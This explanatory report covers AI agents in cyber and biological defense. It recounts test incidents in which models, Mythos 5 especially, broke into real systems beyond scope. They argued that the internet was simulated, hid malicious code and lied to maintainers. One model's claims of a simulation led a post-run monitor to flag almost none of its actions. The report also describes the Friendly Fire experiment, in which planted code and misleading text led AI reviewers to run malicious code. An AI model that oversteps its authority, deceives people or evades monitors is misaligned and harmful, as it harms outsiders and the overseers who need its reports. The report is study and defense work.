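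The people running the tests made many mistakes. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular checked that the environment was sealed, and nobody watched the runs live. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution.

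Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But a well-aligned model would also have prevented most of the harm by stopping once it had good reason to think the targets were real. In September, Anthropic withdrew its first diagnosis and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. The British case is even harder to blame on a setup mistake, since AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Some agents there overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

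### Reasoning toward the answer that lets the task continue

Anthropic's revised diagnosis is that the models engaged in motivated reasoning, reading evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Mythos 5 gave the clearest example of motivated reasoning. Early in its run, it noted that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not okay. It then found reasons to conclude that the internet was simulated. For instance, it took the computer's date of 2026 as proof of a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it concluded that they were part of the exercise.

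To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it pointed to real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way about 1% of the time. So it could recognize the real internet, but it rarely did while working on a plan that depended on the internet being fake.

In another experiment relevant to whether Mythos 5 was reckless, Anthropic replayed the run from the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added clues that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as without the clues. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package,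 and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

Reminders of the exercise's limits quickly lost their effect on Mythos 5. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when three more steps of its own work came in between. Operators of any defensive agent that works for hours or days therefore can't count on it to follow a rule they stated at the start.

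The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7's main fault was failing to check whether it had permission. When Anthropic questioned it at points during its attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorized to be there 75% of the time. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut that share to zero.

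The internal research model seemed the best behaved because it stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models respond better. But in replays from the same point, it backed off only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. When Anthropic replayed the task with an option to end it without penalty if the environment failed, the model always took the option soon after its target went down. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times with a command that didn't work. A reliable way to quit may be one of the easiest safety measures to provide.

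AISI reached similar conclusions about the British test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the worst run in a simulator after editing the model's summary of its earlier work. Each edit added information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

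The same investigation listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. All 15 pointed toward the maintainer being simulated. If the models were just making careless mistakes, we would expect some of the arguments to point the other way.

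Five other models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and newer Claude models, also often attacked after stating that the attack would harm real people. However, the size of this gap depends on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all Claude.

All of these replays share a weakness. They took place in simulations, so a model that said its surroundings were fake was correct. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and each time it claimed that the situation was fake in some way. The software running the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behavior, so the 82% figure isn't a forecast of what the model would do in the real world. But Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably conclude that evaluators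 should take harmful behavior seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### Where the fault may have come from

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the motivated reasoning, but it now says it made a mistake in choosing which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two. The training for one included early versions of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't finish a task within the rules. Anthropic suspected that these exercises made the model lazy. It released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on alignment tests. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

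Makers of other defensive products will face the same temptation. Customers want an agent that keeps trying until it has dealt with the intruder, but that persistence can also make it override limits.

Flawed training tasks may also contribute to break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behavior, but not that it caused OpenAI's incident.

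### What the models hid

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of its four incidents, but it did find weaker signs that Mythos 5 was not being straightforward. When Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubt when it examined the model's internal workings, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

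Mythos 5 concealed its actions in the British test. The Record reports that after a GitHub user publicly identified the malicious code, the agent removed evidence from its code history and said the code was there by accident. It then arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's later assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty.

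The agent aimed these lies at the project's maintainers and users. No agent attacked AISI's own systems or tried to break out of its test environment. A model that deceived its own overseers would be more dangerous, because they are the people who can switch it off.

Motivated reasoning can weaken oversight even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic tested one of the AI monitors it uses to review transcripts after a run, and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which watch runs live, reliably catch this behavior.

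### Six in 141,006 and nine in 43

Anthropic's first count comes to about one run in 23,500, while the count by Britain's AISI comes to about one in five. The rates differ partly because the two bodies counted different things. Anthropic looked for runs in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, while AISI counted any action outside the exercise's scope, including failed attempts. The attempt to slip code into the open-source project would not have counted by Anthropic's standard.

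The runs were also very different. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were all those in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. The 43 British runs all gave hard tasks and open internet access to the model that has done worst in Anthropic's simulations of such exercises, and some of the prompts were faulty. The British runs were also not independent, because later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind.

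Neither figure is a failure rate for deployed defenses. Estimating that rate would require knowing how much real defensive work these agents do and how often they exceed their authority while doing it. Most defensive work doesn't involve orders to break into anything, and the public models have filters that were missing in these tests. But a deployed agent may run continuously on thousands of networks, so even a rate like Anthropic's could mean regular incidents.

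### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own tests. When it resumed, it had a live monitor that blocks an action, ends the run and alerts a person if a model aggressively probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It asked outside testers to keep environments off the internet by default, confirm before each test that they are sealed, and make sure the exercise can be solved. Testers should also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. AISI adopted similar measures and now requires a reason for granting internet access.

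These changes address the causes both bodies identified, and most are simple. Both also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review their incidents. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, even though AISI's test of the model's predecessor had exposed that predecessor's most deceptive behavior.

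Newer, more capable models don't necessarily behave more safely in these tests. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, far less often than Mythos 5. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

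### How far this points toward catastrophe

The incidents are good evidence for one part of the worry, which is that building a cyber defender creates a danger before it has protected anyone. Developers have to train and test its attack skills, often with the filters off. They can reduce the danger by testing in sealed environments, but OpenAI's models got out of one. The risk will be greater with models that are better at finding unknown flaws, which is a skill defenders want.

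It is much less certain that break-ins like these could lead to a catastrophe. None of Anthropic's models tried to copy itself elsewhere or pursued anything except the flag, and AISI likewise concluded that its agents were trying to complete the task they had been set. Ordinary precautions, such as PyPI's automatic checks and a skeptical maintainer, limited the damage. For a catastrophe, a more capable model would have to reach something like a power grid or a hospital network and do serious harm before anyone intervened. So far, only the slow detection has happened, as Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in.

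Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. It says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the most trusted defenders, such as the members of Project Glasswing, use Mythos 5 without those filters, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing safety practices for these defenders.

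The behavior also appears outside hacking exercises. Mythos 5 was tested on simulated programming and data work that it couldn't finish without crossing a boundary, and it tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. Mythos 5.1 never did, which suggests that better training can largely fix this particular fault. But defenders will often give agents tasks that they can't finish without crossing a boundary. An agent told to stop an intruder who is working through another company's server might decide that it has to break into that server.

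Anthropic's usual checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. The company had never tested the model on an exercise that mixed real and simulated elements and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain. A government deciding whether to give an AI agent control over its networks would have to rely on the same kind of checks.

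## Britain's Cyber Shield: defensive agents across national networks

Britain plans to use AI agents to defend government networks and those of essential services such as energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. The agents would search for weaknesses, and would eventually repair them and contain intruders without waiting for a person. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is developing the system, called Cyber Shield, with the government's science and technology department.

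Most of Cyber Shield does not exist yet, so it has no failures to study. But the NCSC has published the design, and one of its senior officials has explained why defensive agents are hard to trust. Other systems also provide evidence, including an experiment that turned AI security reviewers against their users and a 2024 outage in which a security product crashed millions of the computers it was protecting.

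### Red agents and blue agents

Security minister Dan Jarvis outlined the idea in April 2026. In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for a system that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC gave details on July 7.

The design pairs two kinds of agent. A red agent probes its own organization's network for a way in, as a hired human tester would. A blue agent defends the same network, dealing with the weaknesses that the red agent finds and with real intruders. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the six functions that the NCSC thinks a national system needs:

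| Function | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Agents that owners can trust to make significant changes to live systems | Needs more research |
| Federated agents | Agents in different organizations that can identify, trust and communicate with one another | Proposed |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Finding and fixing flaws faster than people can | AI already finds flaws, but fully autonomous repair does not exist |
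| Coordinated detection and response | Agents that warn one another about intruders and contain them | Proposed |
| National-level scanning | Checking important British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses | Exists in some form |
| National-level mitigation | Blocking known malicious sites and networks across the country | The NCSC already blocks malicious sites for public bodies, but a national version is only proposed |

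The NCSC admits that some of these functions need "significant progress in research", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The agents will start by finding flaws, and automated repair will come later. The agency calls its approach "test, iterate, scale" and gave no dates for it in July.

Cyber Shield received £60 million in October, of which £25 million is a challenge fund for British companies, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026). Another £70 million will pay for a new center that uses AI to find flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The Treasury gave no date for deploying the tools and did not specify how far they would act without human oversight.

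The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. But *When AI leaves the lab* reports that in one pilot, as in Project Glasswing, finding flaws was not the same as fixing them.

The NCSC argues for going further because attackers are speeding up. It estimates that AI has cut some of their work from weeks to minutes. In July it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, from first entry to final damage, on a real system. But the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If that forecast is right and the shield takes the five years Keast-Butler has targeted, the attacks could begin years before it is ready, which would put pressure on the government to switch on parts of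 it early.

Many security professionals doubt that agents are what British organizations most need. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse points out that intruders mostly get in through weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. Another expert asks what will happen to all the findings. Galbraith (2026) likewise argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that success depends on execution as well as technology. These critics mainly fear that Cyber Shield will achieve little, but it would be more worrying if it worked well enough for the whole country to depend on it and then went wrong.

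### Who could give the orders

In most accounts, the organizations that own the networks control the agents. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents working under their owners' "control and authority", inside and outside government. But Computer Weekly describes agents that could run national operations for the UK or under individual organizations, within limits that owners, government bodies or regulators might set.

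In an emergency, it would matter whether the NCSC could change the blue agents' settings directly or needed each company's agreement. Suppose the NCSC sees an attack spreading between water companies and wants every blue agent to block a list of internet addresses. If each company has to agree, some will respond slowly or refuse. If the NCSC can order the change directly, it can protect everyone within minutes, but a mistaken order, or one from an intruder who had broken into the NCSC's end of the system, would spread just as quickly.

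A central power to block sites could also be abused. The published plan covers only known malicious sites and networks, and there is no sign that anyone intends to use it for censorship. But the same system could block a newspaper's website if a future government added it to the list. Red agents could also create a security dilemma, because GCHQ hacks foreign systems and could use the agents to do so.

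### Why defenders can't use AI as attackers do

In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, described the main technical difficulty with defensive agents in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker mostly needs a working exploit, and it is usually obvious whether an exploit has worked. Automated systems do well at tasks where success is that easy to judge.

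Suppose an attacker's agent tries a thousand ways into a network and 999 fail. The attacker has lost some computing time and perhaps some secrecy. The agent can easily tell which attempt worked, because it now controls a machine. A defender's agent that blocks a thousand suspicious connections gets much less feedback. If the network is quiet afterwards, the agent may have stopped an attack, there may never have been one, or the intruder may be hiding.

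The agent's mistakes also affect the systems it is defending. Martin reports Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down a company's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that a botched defense that takes down the company's computers would look much like an attack to some board members.

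Chismon's argument is most convincing for live networks, where an agent has to decide whether odd behavior is hostile and what to shut down. A defender could rehearse on a copy of the network, but few organizations know their own networks well enough to build an accurate copy. The argument is less convincing for repairing flaws in programs, because an AI system can work on a copy of the program, check that the old exploit no longer succeeds and run the usual tests. These checks give it a fairly clear measure of success, though the tests may miss a new flaw.

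Companies seem to share his caution. Palmer (2026) reports in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that 25% of security teams surveyed by the security company Flashpoint were actively using AI agents for defense. Another 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption within two years, and 20% had no plans. One respondent wrote that "an agent that’s confidently wrong is worse than one that’s slow."

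Chismon recommends starting defensive agents on low-risk jobs, such as summarizing reports of new threats for human analysts. But he wrote that making autonomous defense safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem, and that organizations shouldn't wait for it. So the agency building Cyber Shield is also telling people not to rely on this kind of system yet.

### Rewriting a hospital's firewall

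The NCSC suggests judging the risk of an automated action by five factors. On a natural reading, these are how many systems the action touches (reach), how badly a mistake would disrupt them (impact), how much people depend on them (criticality), how well anyone can foresee the effects (predictability) and how easily someone can undo those effects (reversibility).

A hospital's blue agent might notice a radiology computer sending data to an unfamiliar server abroad. The agent might then propose firewall rules that would stop every machine in radiology from communicating with anything outside the department.

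The rules would cut off dozens of computers and scanners when only one machine looks infected. A mistake would leave emergency doctors unable to open scans from their own computers, and an hour's delay can decide whether a stroke patient recovers.

The effects are also hard to predict, because hospitals keep old equipment for years and often have no full record of what connects to what. The unfamiliar server might belong to the scanner's manufacturer, which collects maintenance data from the scanner. The change is only partly reversible. An engineer can restore the old rules in minutes, unless the new ones have also blocked the engineer's remote access, but that cannot undo an hour's delay for a patient.

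The proposal does badly on all five criteria, so the agent should not make the change without approval. Disconnecting only the suspicious computer does better on each, and a hospital could reasonably let an agent do that alone at three in the morning. But waiting for approval is also risky. If ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) is already spreading, a twenty-minute delay while someone wakes the duty engineer could do far more harm than an unnecessary disconnection.

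Judging one action at a time can still understate the danger of a national system. To guard against hijacking, a hospital has to consider the worst change the agent's permissions allow. If two hundred hospitals run the same agent and it makes the same mistake in all of them on the same morning, the mistake affects the whole health service, even though each hospital sees only its own firewall.

### Making a security reviewer run malicious code

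Blue agents would be natural targets for hijacking because they have to read what attackers send. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, tested this in an experiment called *Friendly Fire*. They asked AI agents to check other people's code for security problems and got the agents to run malicious code instead.

They tested two widely used programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Both used standard settings, in modes where a separate AI check decides which commands the agent may run without asking a person. The companies recommend these modes as safer than letting an agent run any command unchecked. The modes are also convenient, because users can leave the agent to finish a long job without approving every step.

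The researchers took a real open-source library, a package of code that other programs reuse, and added a malicious program and text meant to mislead an AI reviewer. They then asked the agents to test the library's security. Both agents judged the malicious program safe and ran it without asking for approval. An attacker could use this method to run commands on the reviewer's machine.

The library's ordinary code did not use the malicious program. A developer who used the library without reviewing it would have been unharmed, so the security check itself caused the breach.

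The experiment shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. The researchers did not try to break out of a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so a well-isolated reviewer might have contained the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may resist this trick. Claude Code had also caught a cruder trap that the maintainer of a real library planted in the spring, although other agents fell for it. But attackers can keep revising a trap in private until it works.

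The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody should use AI agents for cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure. It argues that current models take in their instructions and the material they are examining as the same kind of input and can't reliably tell them apart. If so, more training may make hijacking rarer but won't end it.

The experiment better supports the researchers' narrower rule that an agent should not read untrusted material if it can run any command or reach sensitive systems. A hospital could have one agent read suspicious files on a disposable machine that stores no passwords and has no network connection. That agent would pass only a short verdict in a fixed format to the software that controls the firewall.

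Milanov and Khlaaf partly answer this by pointing out that sandboxes have flaws too, citing two in Claude Code's sandbox that became public in 2026. They also warn against using an agent's output for security decisions, because an attacker who can't make the agent run code may still get it to label a dangerous file safe. Separating the agent that reads files from the controls therefore reduces the damage a hijacker can do but does not make the agent's judgment trustworthy. Still, giving up on defensive agents would leave a small number of human defenders facing attackers who keep using AI.

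Cyber Shield would add another problem, because its agents are supposed to warn one another. An attacker who hijacked an agent at one hospital might use it to send a false alert that an ordinary server, perhaps one that handles prescriptions, belongs to criminals. If other agents acted on the alert automatically, they would cut off the server, disrupting hospitals across the country.

### The day a security update crashed 8.5 million computers

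On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches for intruders on its customers' computers. Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows so that malware can't easily switch it off, but a fault there can crash the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and many family doctors in England lost access to patient records.

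CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so engineers had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that, ten days later, about 99% of its software on Windows machines was running again.

The outage is a good example of shared failure, although neither an attacker nor an AI agent's decision caused it. Falcon had features that a national network of blue agents would need, including deep access to important machines and the ability to change its behavior everywhere within minutes.

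A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why shared failure is so dangerous. Suppose a country has ten essential sectors, such as power, water and health, and each has a 1% chance per year of a disastrous failure in its cyber defenses. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. Now suppose all ten adopt the same AI system, which has a 0.5% chance per year of a fault that brings down every defense built on it. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is now at least one in 200, and over ten years it is about 5%.

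The shared system might even look like an improvement to each sector. Suppose it prevents most ordinary failures, so that the chance of a sector's defenses failing for reasons of its own falls from 1% to 0.1%:

| | Separate defenses | One shared AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular sector fails | 1% | About 0.6% |
| Average number of sectors failing per year | 0.1 | About 0.06 |
| Chance that all ten fail in the same year | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 200 |

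Every sector is now safer, and the average number of failures has dropped by about 40%. A water company or hospital comparing products would be right to choose the shared system. But together, their choices would create a real chance of every sector failing at once. Nobody would see this risk in the safety record, because in most years the shared system would do better.

Losing ten sectors together is also much worse than losing them one at a time. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another hospital and engineers can come from elsewhere. If power, communications and hospitals all fail on the same day, there may be no one free to help.

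Real sectors were never fully independent. They already share Windows, cloud providers and the electricity grid, so the chance of separate defenses all failing together is far higher than one in 100 billion billion. A shared defensive agent would therefore increase the risk by less than in the example, but it would still add a new way for all the sectors to fail together.

### Separate owners and different models

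The NCSC's federated design would help with some of this. If each organization controls its own agents, no single official can misuse all of them, and an operator that sees a problem can switch off its own agents. This is part of what Vitalik Buterin means by decentralized defense.

But separate ownership does little to protect organizations from a fault in software they share. CrowdStrike's customers were thousands of independent organizations that owned their own computers. Some had chosen to run an older version of the software as a precaution against bad releases, but the faulty update reached them anyway because that setting did not cover updates of this type. Similarly, a hospital may control what its blue agent is allowed to do but not when the supplier changes the model inside it.

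Using different models is a more direct remedy. Suppose five of the ten sectors use one supplier's system and five use another's, and each system has a 0.5% yearly chance of a fault that brings down all its customers. If the faults are independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same year is one in 40,000, but the chance that at least one fails and disables five sectors doubles to about 1%. Variety therefore makes total collapse much rarer and partial collapse more frequent, which is probably worthwhile if the sectors still running can help the others.

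Different brands of AI may not fail independently, though. Milanov and Khlaaf designed their attack for Claude Code, and it worked without further changes on Codex, whose model a different company had trained. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI went ahead with the open-source attack when AISI replayed it. If one fault in ten affected both suppliers' systems, the chance of losing all ten sectors would rise from one in 40,000 to at least one in 2,000.

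Variety also takes money and time, because an organization that runs two systems has to test both, train people to use both, and ensure that each interprets the other's warnings correctly. There are also few frontier developers to choose from, and the ones Britain depends on most are American. In June, Washington's order against Anthropic cut British users off from Mythos 5. According to Stan, a British minister said in October, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The challenge fund could help, but not if the winning British companies build on the same few American models.

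### What human approval costs

Human approval should catch some mistakes that separate owners and different models would miss. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes interim guidance that the agency issued in August. Under this guidance, an organization should first decide whether an agent may only make suggestions, may act when a person approves each step, or may act alone. The more freedom the agent has, the stronger the other controls need to be. The NCSC also advises against relying on the model's built-in safety features, which seems wise given *Friendly Fire*.

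Requiring approvals slows the response. If an attacker needs minutes and an approval takes half an hour, the approval may come too late. Approvals also take up a lot of staff time. If a hospital's agent asks for 200 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, the checks add up to nearly 17 hours of work, more than two people can do in ordinary shifts. In practice, the staff would start approving requests after a glance.

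The AI Now Institute warns of "automation bias", where people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and "prompt fatigue", where they stop reading requests that never seem to matter. A tired engineer might well approve the malicious program in *Friendly Fire*, particularly if the agent reported that it had checked the program and found it safe. Human approval offers real protection only if requests are rare and the person has enough time and independent information to refuse.

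So it makes sense to save human approval for actions that do badly on the five criteria, such as cutting off a whole hospital department, and let agents handle small, reversible ones alone. For cases in between, some network equipment already lets an engineer make a change that undoes itself unless someone confirms it within a few minutes. An agent could use this feature to block a suspicious connection at once. If the change also cut off the staff who had to confirm it, the old rules would return automatically.

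Suppliers need to try each shared update on a few machines before sending it to everyone. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for this kind of update. Most changes could wait an hour for a trial, but that could be too long when defenders need to stop malware that is spreading quickly. A trial would also miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, or a hijacker who waits until the update is everywhere before acting.

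Even with these measures, Britain would still need to cope when the agents fail. In October the Cabinet Office said officials were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. It is also considering how to identify and report near misses. Those reports would be valuable because a national system might go years without a disaster while the same small fault kept appearing in different hospitals. Hospitals and utilities would also need to practice working with the agents switched off, and to keep employing people who know how to do so.

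## AI for biodefense: OpenAI's Rosalind program

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, an AI model trained for research in biology and drug development. In May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, a program that gives selected groups free use of the model toprepare for pandemics and biological attacks. Like Project Glasswing, the program depends on vetted access. A software company can send a patch to millions of devices overnight, but protecting millions of people from a new virus takes factories, clinics and months of work. Defenders may therefore need much longer than an attacker to benefit from a powerful biology model, even if they get it first.

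### Who gets the model

GPT-Rosalind can search the scientific literature, analyze genetic data and help plan experiments. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users on secure systems. At first only US organizations could apply. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide in September and added sponsored access for university labs in October, as described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

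OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published on May 29, describes a biodefense program with two tracks. The first pays for outside developers to build defensive tools for tasks such as modeling how a disease spreads, detecting outbreaks early and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The second gives selected US agencies and allied partners access for public health and biodefense work, including diagnostics and vaccine development.

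The first partners do different kinds of work. Fourth Eon Biosecurity helps DNA suppliers spot dangerous orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with simulations and lab tests to design drugs and vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes, both for treatments and for studying new biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that CEPI's work with the model covers an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, caused by a strain that had no licensed vaccine.

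The application form for OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks how a team will use the model responsibly, control access to it, and share the results. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. That is a good rule for a study of air filters, but an awkward one for a study of how a pathogen might evade a vaccine, because the results could help someone make such a pathogen.

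As with Glasswing, OpenAI chooses the defenders. It briefed the White House before the launch but set its own terms, because about a week earlier President Trump had postponed an order that would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI rates the model "High" in biology and chemistry, below its top level, "Critical". It defines a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already given the same rating to GPT-5.5, the general model from which it trained the June version of Rosalind.

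OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two on skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also gives scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
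| Knowledge relevant to making biological weapons | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Working out why virology experiments failed | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Telling which of five similar proteins binds to a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that certain proteins bind strongly | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

Rosalind clearly outperforms both general models only at fixing unpublished lab procedures. Such hands-on knowledge is hard to find online, and lacking it has probably stopped many would-be attackers. Rosalind does worse than both models on virology, and OpenAI notes that it did not specifically train Rosalind on virology or on creating biological threats. Rosalind's protein score is far below the 50% that OpenAI treats as a cause for concern.

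Rosalind differs from OpenAI's general models more in which questions it answers than in its knowledge of weapons, which is not much greater. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a weapon. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its general models. It relies instead on choosing trustworthy customers, watching for signs of misuse and withdrawing access from anyone who breaks the rules.

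This makes safety depend heavily on the model's own refusals, which can change from one version to the next. The nonprofit SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's newest general model, tested with its biological filters off, rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening. Earlier models had usually refused such requests without filters. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters made up for the model's failure to refuse. If a version of Rosalind had the same fault, no real-time filter would catch the answer.

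The measured benefits are modest. Rosalind scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of practical lab work, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and 63.4% against 58.8% on a set of research tasks judged by outside experts. The gain on long genomics tasks was about one point. OpenAI has published no results showing that Rosalind has helped develop a vaccine faster or detect an outbreak sooner. In February, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a 40% cut in the cost of making proteins, but Buntz points out that this figure is for a whole automated laboratory, and the model running it was GPT-5.

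Assessments like this one also go out of date quickly. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, include one on how coronaviruses enter cells. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported lab evidence that proteins designed by the company's general models bound to five targets. If the general models can design proteins too, OpenAI's restrictions on Rosalind can't keep that capability away from attackers, and defenders then depend on the general models' safeguards.

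### Which defenses need dangerous knowledge

In June, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) laid out a plan that includes clean air, protective equipment, early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. These tasks differ enormously in how much they require an AI to know about making a pathogen worse. A rough ordering, from least to most, might look like this:

| Task | What the AI would do | What an attacker could learn |
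|---|---|---|
| Clean air and protective equipment | Compare filters and masks, and plan where to put them | Very little |
| Outbreak modeling and early warning | Forecast spread and look for unusual patterns in clinic or wastewater data | Which outbreaks the system would miss |
| Diagnostics | Find genetic markers and design tests for them | Which changes would make a test fail |
| Screening DNA orders | Judge whether a sequence could make something harmful | Which designs would pass |
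| Countermeasures to engineered pathogens | Predict how a pathogen could change, and design a drug or vaccine that still works | Which changes would make it more dangerous |

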